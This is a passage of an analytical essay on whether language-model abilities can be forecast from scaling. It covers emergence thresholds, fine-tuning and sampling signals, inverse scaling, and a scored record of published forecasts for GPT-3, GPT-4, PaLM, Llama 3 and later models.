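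This reply works for MMLU and C-Eval but leaves the question open for GSM8K, because the continuous measures covered only the two exam benchmarks. The p¹⁰ argument applies most strongly to GSM8K because it requires several correct steps and an exact final answer.

Scores also rose gradually once loss fell below 2.2, rather than leaping as the word "emergent" suggests. Once the threshold is known, a scaling law for loss gives the model size needed to reach it. But researchers found the value of 2.2 by training models that passed it, and it applies only to the mix of text and the vocabulary used for those models. Du and colleagues caution that larger models may not have any further thresholds.

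Other work suggests that some thresholds are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric does not remove that requirement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment in which small transformers learned addition from different random seeds. Even under a continuous measure, their errors on longer sums fell into two clusters, one for runs that had learned a method that works on long numbers and one for runs that had not. If the share of successful runs rises slowly with size, the average over many runs will look smooth, but a company that trains its largest model once will see only a single success or failure.

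### When only a complete answer is useful

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under right-or-wrong marking but climbs steadily under a finer measure. Many users need a fully correct answer, so the finer measure is irrelevant to them. One wrong token may stop a program from running, and one wrong digit may send a bank transfer to the wrong account. Usefulness can therefore change abruptly even if nothing abrupt happens inside the model. Someone who needs all 10 tokens right gains very little when accuracy per token rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but a great deal when it rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

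The metric explanation could still help such a user by making the jump predictable. A forecaster could extrapolate accuracy per token, which changes smoothly, and convert the result into accuracy on whole answers. But the conversion magnifies any error in the forecast, especially for longer answers. Suppose the forecast is 0.98 per token, give or take 0.01. The model would then get between 74% and 90% of 10-token answers right, but between 5% and 37% of 100-token answers. A model's mistakes also tend to cluster, as when it fails to carry a digit, so the conversion formula, which assumes mistakes are independent, may itself be wrong by an unknown amount.

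The objection therefore weakens the claim that abilities appear abruptly more than it supports the claim that people can predict them. Schaeffer and colleagues explained past jumps using existing models, but predicting a jump requires a signal from models that still fail at the task.

### Signals from models that still fail

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get such a signal by giving small models extra training on the task. They worked with saved copies of OpenLLaMA models that had 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their description of a score resembles the bend that Du's team found:

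score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's loss in pretraining, B is the score by guessing, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and A is how steeply they rise. Fine-tuning on the task moved E to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. The team fitted a formula to this movement, with D the number of examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

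They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. This predicts the loss at which models will start to succeed without fine-tuning, based only on models that can't yet do so.

On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. In the best cases, the method worked with models that had used a quarter of the compute needed for success. That gives little advance warning. By the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, quadrupling the compute lowers a loss of 2.2 by only about 0.15, so an error of 0.1 would be most of the difference. Compute also grew by far more than a factor of four from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The method was tested retrospectively, on tasks that larger models could already do.

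Snell's experiments partly support nostalgebraist's view that scale mostly makes existing skills more reliable. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was often enough to bring out a skill in models that seemed to lack it, and so few examples could hardly teach school mathematics from nothing. But below a certain level of pretraining, fine-tuned models failed as well, so the skill wasn't present at every size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a related view from Lu and others, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

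*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues, proposes another way to get a signal, which is to let the model try many times. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts scores zero on almost any ordinary test, but researchers can estimate its success rate by sampling answers until one is correct and counting the attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models of increasing size succeed once in 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 attempts. An ordinary test would give all three a zero, but on logarithmic axes their success rates form a straight line that a forecaster can extend.

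This method needs a task on which lucky guesses are rare and an automatic way to check answers, because marking 100,000 attempts by hand is impractical. The sum of two three-digit numbers lies between 200 and 1,998, so a model guessing at random in that range would be right about once in 1,800 attempts, and a similar success rate would not be evidence that it can add. On multiple-choice tests, guessing succeeds so often that repeated attempts reveal little. If a model lacks a necessary layer or was not trained on the relevant facts, its true success rate may be zero, or so close to zero that no practical number of attempts would show progress.

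### Forecasting the moment during training

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) asks when an ability will appear in a model that is already being trained. This is a single-author preprint about very small models, but its tests are unusually strict because Howe recorded the rules and the criteria for failure in a public code repository before running the experiments they applied to.

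The ability is induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If "A B" has appeared and "A" comes up again, the model predicts "B". Researchers already knew that transformers do this with a particular circuit, and that one part of it, a component that attends to the previous token, forms first. Howe used the formation of that part as an early warning of induction.

The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The models acquired induction in almost the same order as their alarms went off (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected induction roughly as it appeared.

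Howe then kept the rule unchanged, including its 300-step window, and applied it to new runs. The ability appeared within the window in 10 of 10 wider models and in 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms for these models.

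To try to break the rule, Howe next built a language in which looking at the preceding token is useful even without induction, and trained 10 models on it that could not learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm for all 10. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave none. Such blocked runs are valuable because a method tested only on models that do acquire an ability may be detecting something that happens in every model.

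The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed, because the gap between the alarm and the ability became 2.27 times as long when Howe halved the learning rate. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe made this the new rule, and it was right in all 5 runs at a learning rate not used before. By Lakatos's standard this is a legitimate revision because the new rule predicted new results, though five runs are few. The registration was also in Howe's own repository, so no outside group controlled it.

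Forecasting across training time is much easier than forecasting across model size. Howe's alarm goes off when a run is already about 84% of the way to the ability. A company could use it to stop a run or to test a model more carefully, but not to decide whether to build a model ten times larger.

Snell's team used copies saved during training as stand-ins for models of different sizes, reasoning that models with equal loss perform alike. Howe's results suggest that this substitution has limits. The one-layer models could never learn induction, however long they trained. And in the published Pythia series, models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters all acquired induction after about 2.1 billion tokens. The timing depended on the amount of text, and size made no visible difference. Knowing when the smallest model acquired induction would therefore not have helped predict a size threshold,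 since there was none in that range.

### When larger models do worse

Abilities can also decline. Howe notes that the smallest Pythia model partly lost induction later in training, when its score on one measure of the induction circuit fell from 0.93 to 0.36. More often, researchers report that larger models do worse than smaller ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, larger GPT-3 models repeated those misconceptions more often. Wei and colleagues also cite studies in which larger models showed more social bias when a question was ambiguous, and repeated more of their training text word for word.

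This is consistent with the loss claim, since a model that predicts human writing better also reproduces more of its mistakes. But it counts against the score claim, because here a lower loss brings a lower score.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven tasks won prizes. In one, the model must end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models have memorised the saying better and are more likely to give the familiar ending. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the declines to four causes: memorised text that overrides the instruction, undesirable patterns copied from the training data, an easier task hidden inside the real one, and worked examples that are correct but misleading.

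Many of the declines reversed in larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and three co-authors tested the eleven tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which had used five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores kept falling on only four tasks, while they fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on one of the prize tasks too. Wei and his co-authors attribute the U shape to the hidden easier task: small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models do the one in the prompt.

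An invented example shows how this misleads a forecaster. On a yes-or-no test, a model that guesses scores 50%, and a model that does the easier task gets every answer wrong.

| Parameters | Questions on which the model guesses | Does the easier task | Does the real task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 80% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 100 billion | 45% | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
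| 1 trillion | 10% | 20% | 70% | 75% |

A straight line through the first three scores predicts about 17% for the largest model, but that model scores 75%. Testing the models on more questions would not have improved the prediction, because the scores were accurate and the trend was real. An S-curve would also have failed, because it can only rise or only fall, and the scores changed direction. To predict that change, the forecaster would have had to notice the easier task and measure separately how often models did it and how often they did the intended task.

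A rising trend can reverse for the same reason, if larger models learn a habit that smaller ones could not. The effect of a training method can also reverse with size. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at about 68 billion. A laboratory that had tried the method only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it. Other researchers soon made a similar method work at 11 billion parameters with a different architecture, so the size at which the method began to help was not fixed.

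A score well below chance is one sign that a decline may reverse. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions should be right half the time. If a model scores 27.5% on a large test, it is responding to something in the questions in the wrong way, and a larger model might respond to the same thing correctly. But four of the eleven prize tasks were still getting worse at 540 billion parameters, and their falling scores alone could not show whether, or at what size, they would start to improve.

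## Forecasts published before the models, and how they came out

Nearly all the score predictions described so far were back-tests. Far fewer people published a forecast before the result was known. Some were outsiders who extended published curves, and some worked for the companies that trained the models. Others relied on judgement, and a few of them expected scaling to disappoint.

### Finnveden's curves

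Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) is the most thorough forecast by an outsider. It extends the published scores of the eight GPT-3 models to models nobody had built.

Finnveden plotted scores against loss rather than model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed according to the scaling laws of the time. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, so extrapolating from model size would have understated the benefit of scaling. He used the 2020 formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate how much compute each further drop in loss would take.

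To put unlike tests on one graph, he rescaled each score:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Finnveden set the ceiling about 5 points above the human score. If people score 90% on a test with four options per question, for example, the ceiling is 95% and chance is 25%. A model that gets 60% right then has a rescaled score of (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%. He had no good data on the ceiling for translation and guessed 55 BLEU.

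Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories and weighted each category equally. Arithmetic had 10 tests, while the average category had about 4.5, so a plain average over tests bends sharply upwards at the largest model. The average over categories bends much less. He showed both graphs and explained his choice, but his conclusion that GPT-3 was in line with the smaller models depends partly on this weighting.

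He fitted straight lines and S-curves. He thought the S-curves were a more sensible median guess, and more likely to be too low than too high. He left the inference test ANLI out of both fits. He also left arithmetic and unscrambling words out of the straight lines, because scores on them had stayed flat and then risen sharply. He disclosed these exceptions in advance, but they were the tasks on which new abilities had seemed to appear, so the forecast was mainly about tasks that were already improving steadily.

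Finnveden concluded that near-ceiling scores on these benchmarks would require at least a 1,000-fold increase in compute, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would be "somewhat surprised" if a hundredfold increase were enough, and thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough. He gave no error margin, but noted that another published set of constants for the same scaling law raised his compute estimates two to five times, and he treated that as the minimum uncertainty.

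### How he scored himself

Google's PaLM came out in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. Google did not report a loss that Finnveden could use, so he inferred one from those two numbers. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* found that the average across categories was right on the S-curve. SuperGLUE was above its curve, common-sense reasoning and reading were on theirs, and trivia, pronoun puzzles and passage-completion tests were below. Performance on ANLI had improved a great deal, which Finnveden did not find surprising for a task near the bottom of an S-curve.

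He didn't rely much on the average because its weights were arbitrary. He also pointed out that two years of better methods should have lifted PaLM above a curve fitted to GPT-3, so landing on the curve was, if anything, slightly disappointing. The result therefore didn't support his guess that the S-curves would prove too low.

By then Hoffmann and colleagues had also shown that the 2020 scaling laws divided compute poorly between model size and training data, which made the graph's horizontal axis unreliable. The two teams' losses were not directly comparable because the teams used different text and tokens. In May 2023 Finnveden rebuilt the axis using Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula with its original constants, but without the irreducible loss.

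For PaLM he entered the parameters and tokens directly, which gives 0.042 for limited size and 0.192 for limited data, or 0.234 in total. For the GPT-3 models he instead started from each model's reported loss, used the 2020 laws to find the smallest combination of parameters and tokens that would reach it, and entered those numbers. He did this because he thought the small GPT-3 models probably had settings too poor to benefit from all 300 billion tokens. The two methods differ by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself, measured as the compute a well-balanced model would need.

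Even before he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, the new axis implied faster progress, because better-balanced training reaches the same loss with less compute.

| Model scored | Models behind the curves | How Finnveden placed the model on the axis | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | GPT-3 series | Published size and tokens, 2020 laws | On trend |
| PaLM-2 (2023) | GPT-3 series and PaLM | Leaked size and tokens, 2022 formula | Slightly above or below trend, depending on the compute assumed |
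| GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-3 series and PaLM | Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | On trend, over four benchmarks |

PaLM-2 provides the weakest of these tests. Its size and data came from a press leak, and Finnveden's safe bounds for its effective compute ran from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM-2 did slightly better than the curve predicted at the low end and slightly worse at the high end. He also had to switch from few-shot to one-shot scores because Google had reported only one-shot results. PaLM-2 also differed from PaLM in more than scale. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2023), Google describes the largest PaLM-2 as significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but trained with more compute, and also credits careful data selection and a more efficient architecture and training objective.

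OpenAI had published GPT-4 scores on only 4 of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the predicted curve on the ARC science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and matched it on HellaSwag. It scored below the curve on WinoGrande and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. Finnveden again judged the average to be on trend, or slightly below it after allowing for better methods.

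GPT-4 also allows a rough check of his original statement about compute, because it used about 65 times as much as GPT-3, close to the hundredfold increase he doubted would be enough. It scored 96.3% on ARC and 95.3% on HellaSwag, both near the ceiling, but 87.5% on WinoGrande and 80.9 on DROP. In this small sample, he was too cautious about two of the four tests.

The average stayed on trend across three later models, which is a success for the claim about scores. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because Finnveden estimated each model's position on the axis, and he changed the formula and refitted the curves between the first test and the other two. He disclosed all of this, and none of it was improper. But he didn't state how far off the average would have to be to count as a failure.

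### Two other outsiders

*Predictions for GPT-N*, another forum post from 2020, sorts GPT-3's benchmarks by the shape of their curves. Its author compared the possible shapes formally for a few tests and judged the rest by eye, and warned that eight model sizes left a lot of uncertainty. The post concludes that about half of the skills would not improve much with larger models. Some of the sorting can be compared with later results:

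| Benchmark | Shape the post gave in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| WiC | Levelling off | PaLM's largest version rose well above chance, where GPT-3 had been stuck |
| HellaSwag | Levelling off | GPT-4 reached 95.3% |
| WinoGrande | Unclear | GPT-4 reached 87.5% |
| ARC | Linear | GPT-4 reached 96.3% |
| SuperGLUE | Linear | PaLM was above Finnveden's S-curve |
| ANLI | Stepped, unclear | PaLM gained a great deal |

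The forecast was clearly wrong about WiC, where the curve was flat because accuracy had never risen from the bottom. One reader had objected at the time that some of these flat tasks might, like arithmetic, improve sharply past some threshold, and WiC did. The HellaSwag forecast is harder to score. As another reader pointed out, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so every such curve levels off eventually, and scoring the forecast requires a numerical definition of "levelling off". The forecasts for the linear group did better, but most people would also have guessed that those lines would keep rising.

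A third reader made the most specific forecast of the discussion. The reader predicted that the next GPT would not come from OpenAI or be called GPT, that it would have between 1 and 5 trillion parameters, and that Nvidia, Amazon, Google or another large company would release it to the public before the end of 2020. No such model appeared. The reader declined to bet at even odds on the part about OpenAI. Like the March 2019 forecast about GPT-3, this was mostly a guess about companies' plans.

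A better test of scaling laws came in February 2023, when a forecaster predicted GPT-4's MMLU score a month before OpenAI released the model. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* is the forecaster's own account. The forecaster guessed GPT-4's compute, used a scaling law to convert it into a loss, and predicted the MMLU score from that loss using a straight line fitted to earlier models. The forecast was 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, but an outsider could not have known its score.

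The forecaster called the prediction for GPT-4 fairly accurate, with an error of 8.1%. A reader replied that near the top of a scale, one should compare the share of wrong answers. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, but it got 13.6% wrong, so the forecast overestimated its mistakes by about half. Both calculations are correct, and the two disagreed because nobody had chosen a measure of error beforehand. It is more useful to compare the forecast with a simple baseline. The record at the time was 75.2%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 11 points, compared with 7 for the scaling law.

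The forecaster also assumed too little compute, 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. Some of the shortfall in the score may therefore come from underestimating OpenAI's compute rather than from the method. The forecaster also tried to check the predicted loss of 1.87 nats against OpenAI's graph, reading GPT-4's loss as 1.2 bits per word and converting this to 1.73 nats. That conversion is backwards, and 1.2 bits is 0.83 nats. In any case, OpenAI had measured loss on computer code, so its graph could not be used to check a forecast about ordinary text.

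### What OpenAI and Meta forecast for their own models

OpenAI had better information than any outsider. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it describes two forecasts that it made from smaller models trained in the same way. The first was of loss, using a power law with a floor:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are constants fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at partial results, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4's loss falls on the dotted line that shows the prediction. OpenAI does not state the predicted or measured loss in the text, or how large an error it would have accepted.

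The second forecast was of scores on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that produce a working program, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The left side of the formula is 0.69 for a model that solves every problem half the time and 0.11 for one that solves them 90% of the time, so it shrinks towards zero as models improve. The formula can't be used if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

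OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It then registered a forecast for each group before training ended, using only information from before training began. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. OpenAI writes that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI does not explain this odd result.

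This is good evidence that a company can forecast scores on tasks its small models sometimes manage. It has little bearing on whether scaling produces new abilities, because a new ability would have appeared in the 15 problems that were excluded. OpenAI also published no forecast for the whole benchmark, on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

OpenAI names Hindsight Neglect, a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, as an example of what remains hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds. The good bets in the worked examples all happen to pay off, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, and the obvious extrapolation was a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI reports no registered forecast for the task, although people sometimes count the result as a failed forecast.

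OpenAI published the registered predictions only alongside the results. It also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. It promised to register predictions for more abilities before future training runs, and said it hoped others would do the same.

Meta used the two-step method to forecast the ARC Challenge score of the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. It then fitted a line relating compute to the loss on correct answers, and an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. The final model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated its score.

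Meta describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, which is about right for the first step, where the factor is 3,800. For the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more compute than the small ones and so gave the S-curve data points much higher up. This was a sensible way to avoid guessing where the curve bends, although Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer. Meta shows the result for one benchmark and states no margin. It says the method allows a forecast before training starts, but does not say when it made this one. Readers cannot tell whether Meta tried other benchmarks, or how those came out.

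### Forecasts by judgement

People predicting next year's best score can consider new methods, larger budgets and anything else. Their forecasts test whether they foresaw progress from any source, and usually include a margin of error.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts through the company Hypermind on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters gave full probability distributions. For June 2022 they expected about 57% on MMLU, and the best model scored 68%. For MATH, where the best score was then 7%, they expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found this startling and wrote that the top of his own range might not have reached 50%, but that he assumed the forecasters were right. A Google model scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022. On both benchmarks, the results for that first year were in the far tail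 of the forecasters' distributions. Results on the other two benchmarks, which covered image and video recognition, were less extreme.

The forecasters had stated their margins of error, so this counts as a clear failure rather than a slightly low forecast. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt writes that he and the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress. He had argued earlier that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but admitted that there were no registered predictions to check this against. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU so that others could score them.

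The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions. It later reported that on four AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the AI experts about 25%. In a 2026 report on a newer panel, the institute judged that its median expert was still underestimating progress.

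Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the results for 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. That is close, though the best score had already jumped from 2% to 24% with one new model. The other forecasts were too low. On Cybench, which tests computer security skills, the median was 20 points below the result. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median was 60%. Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

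Some enthusiasts' forecasts were far too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2%. The same list marks as false a forecast that a small model with GPT-4's abilities and effectively unlimited memory would arrive within six months.

### The sceptics' forecasts

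Sceptics have made fewer testable forecasts. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however large the model became. The forecast failed within about a year, when GPT-3.5, a text-only successor to GPT-3, could answer this correctly. One example does not refute his wider view that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, although he chose the example himself. His broader claim that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence has no date or test attached and remains open.

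Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, became known for listing simple questions that language models get wrong. *GPT-2*, an index to Scott Alexander's blog, describes one of Marcus's articles as showing "a bunch of easy problems that GPT-2 failed on". Such a list describes one model's failures, and is a forecast only if its author adds that larger models will fail on the same questions. Alexander took the opposite side, predicting in the title of a post, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", at least that larger models would make fewer such mistakes.

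Marcus published forecasts for GPT-4 in December 2022, and Gwern's *‘GPT-4’ directory* lists them among the speculation before its release. He expected it to keep making foolish errors, to reason unreliably and to state falsehoods fluently. All of this came true, and OpenAI concedes in its report that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts and makes reasoning errors. But every earlier language model had done the same, and Marcus gave no error rate, so his forecasts were about as safe as predicting that "larger models will be more capable". A forecast that GPT-4 would get at least 30% of MMLU wrong, as GPT-3.5 did, would have been riskier, and it would have been wrong.

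In 2022, Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks include cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The forecast stands for now, but it covers AI of any kind, so if Marcus lost, that would not show that scaling language models had been enough.

Nostalgebraist, who had found GPT-3's results unsurprising, argued in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* that enthusiasts expect the next affordable step in scale to bring a meaningful gain in intelligence mostly because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. This is a fair criticism of generalizing from a single case, but it is too vague to score as a forecast, since "meaningful" has no threshold and "may disappoint" allows for either outcome. The next step did bring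 a large gain by most people's standards. MMLU scores rose from 43.9% to 86.4%, though OpenAI had changed more than scale.

### The record

| Forecast | Method | Forecast figure | Result | Margin stated? | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, 2020 | S-curves from loss | A curve for each category | Average on trend for PaLM and GPT-4, with misses both ways | No | Score |
| *Predictions for GPT-N*, 2020 | Shapes of curves | WiC levels off | PaLM rose well above chance | No | Score, new-ability |
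| OpenAI, GPT-4 loss | Power law with a floor | On a graph only | Very close | No | Loss |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | Power law in pass rate | On a graph, one group of six | Close; too high for the easiest group | No | Score |
| Meta, Llama 3 on ARC Challenge | Two steps | On a graph only | Slightly above forecast | No | Score |
| Outsider, GPT-4 on MMLU, 2023 | Scaling law and straight line | 79.4% | 86.4% | No | Score |
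| Hypermind, MMLU for 2022 | Judgement | 57% | 68% | Yes | Progress from any source |
| Hypermind, MATH for 2025 | Judgement | 52% | 50.3% by 2022 | Yes | Progress from any source |
| Survey, FrontierMath for 2025 | Judgement | 40% | 40.7% | Median only | Progress from any source |
| Survey, OSWorld for 2025 | Judgement | 60% | 72.6% | Median only | Progress from any source |
| Survey, Cybench for 2025 | Judgement | 20 points below the result | Above forecast | Median only | Progress from any source |
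| Online forecast, Humanity's Last Exam for 2025 | Judgement | 75% | 37.2% | No | Progress from any source |
| LeCun, 2022 | Argument | Text-only models never learn the table example | GPT-3.5 could answer it | Not needed | New-ability |
| Marcus on GPT-4, 2022 | Argument | Errors persist | They did | No | Too loose |
| Marcus's bet, 2022 | Argument | Fewer than three of five tasks by 2029 | Open | Yes | Progress from any source |

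Forecasts of loss have the best record, but there are few of them. OpenAI successfully forecast the loss of GPT-3 and later GPT-4, though it also ran both tests itself. There are more forecasts of benchmark scores. Extrapolated curves did well on average scores and on tasks that small models could partly do. The one outsider who predicted a specific score on a single benchmark missed by 7 points.

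Almost none of the forecasts listed here test the claim about new abilities. No forecaster named a task that every existing model failed and the scale at which models would begin to succeed. The closest were two negative forecasts, that performance on WiC would stay flat and that the table example would stay out of reach. Both were wrong, which shows that some people underestimated scaling, but not that anyone knew what would appear or when. None of the forecasts directly tests generality either. Finnveden's average covers 11 kinds of task, but all of them existed before he made his forecast.

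Publication bias probably improves the companies' apparent record most. A laboratory can leave a failed forecast out of its report, and the public would never learn of it. OpenAI at least mentioned its miss on the easiest problems. The amateurs posted their forecasts before the results, so they could not withdraw a bad one so quietly, and their errors are larger. Selection also distorts the sceptics' record, because people remember LeCun's table example for being wrong but seldom quote a sceptic's correct forecast of a dull result. The Hypermind forecasts are the least affected by either bias, because Steinhardt chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, the forecasters stated their margins, and he published the scores although they were poor.

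## Whether later gains came from scaling one architecture

MMLU scores nearly doubled from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had changed more than scale, and the effect of scale is even harder to isolate in later models. Companies kept enlarging their networks after 2019, but they also changed the training text, the training methods and the way people use the models. We therefore can't infer from a high score in 2026 what size alone would have achieved.

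### What changed besides size

| Change since GPT-2 | What it does | Change of architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | A layer holds many feed-forward blocks, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them | Yes |
| Attention variants | Tokens draw on only part of the earlier text, or attention steps share stored results to save memory | Yes |
| New position codes, activation functions and rescaling steps | Small changes inside each layer make training steadier or cheaper | Yes |
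| Optimisers and learning-rate schedules | The training program adjusts the parameters by a different rule | No |
| Data selection | Filters pick better pages from much larger collections | No |
| Instruction tuning | The model trains further on instructions paired with good replies | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewards outputs that succeed, such as correct answers to mathematics problems | No |
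| Longer reasoning at run time | The model writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers | No |
| Tools and harnesses | A program around the model runs code, searches the web or keeps notes between calls | No, it lies outside the network |

None of the architectural changes replaces the transformer, so anyone who claimed in 2019 that AI would not need a fundamentally different network has been right so far. But that claim is weaker than the claim that enlarging the network would be enough, because most of these changes can raise a model's scores without making it larger.

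Mixture-of-experts layers also make a model's size harder to define. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 16 experts but uses only a fraction of its parameters, about 17 billion, on any one token. The older scaling laws use a single parameter count, N, to represent both how much a model can store and how much computation it does per token.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of a larger pretraining run. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rose with compute across eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months and which had between 1 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 did as well as this trend implied for a tenfold increase, or slightly better.

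Others thought GPT-4.5 was a failure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

Both readings can be right because they make different comparisons. GPT-4.5's gain was roughly what a tenfold increase in compute had produced before, while a competitor had achieved better coding results with a smaller model by other means. But the on-trend result is fairly weak evidence for scaling. It is a back-test, and it applies a slope measured on Meta's models to OpenAI's, although Ruan and colleagues had found that slopes differed fourfold between families. Two years of better data and methods should also have lifted GPT-4.5 above a trend based on compute alone, an allowance Finnveden also made for PaLM.

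GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored higher than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, and the publication *Transformer* calculates that another such step would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP.

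GPT-5 beat a model that had probably used more training compute. This doesn't contradict the scaling-law claim about loss, which compares models that differ only in scale. But it shows that training compute alone is not a reliable way to rank models from different years. Chinchilla had already beaten a larger model trained with the same compute.

### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests made up of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% on this version in 2020. After four years of enormous increases in pretraining scale, GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 76%.

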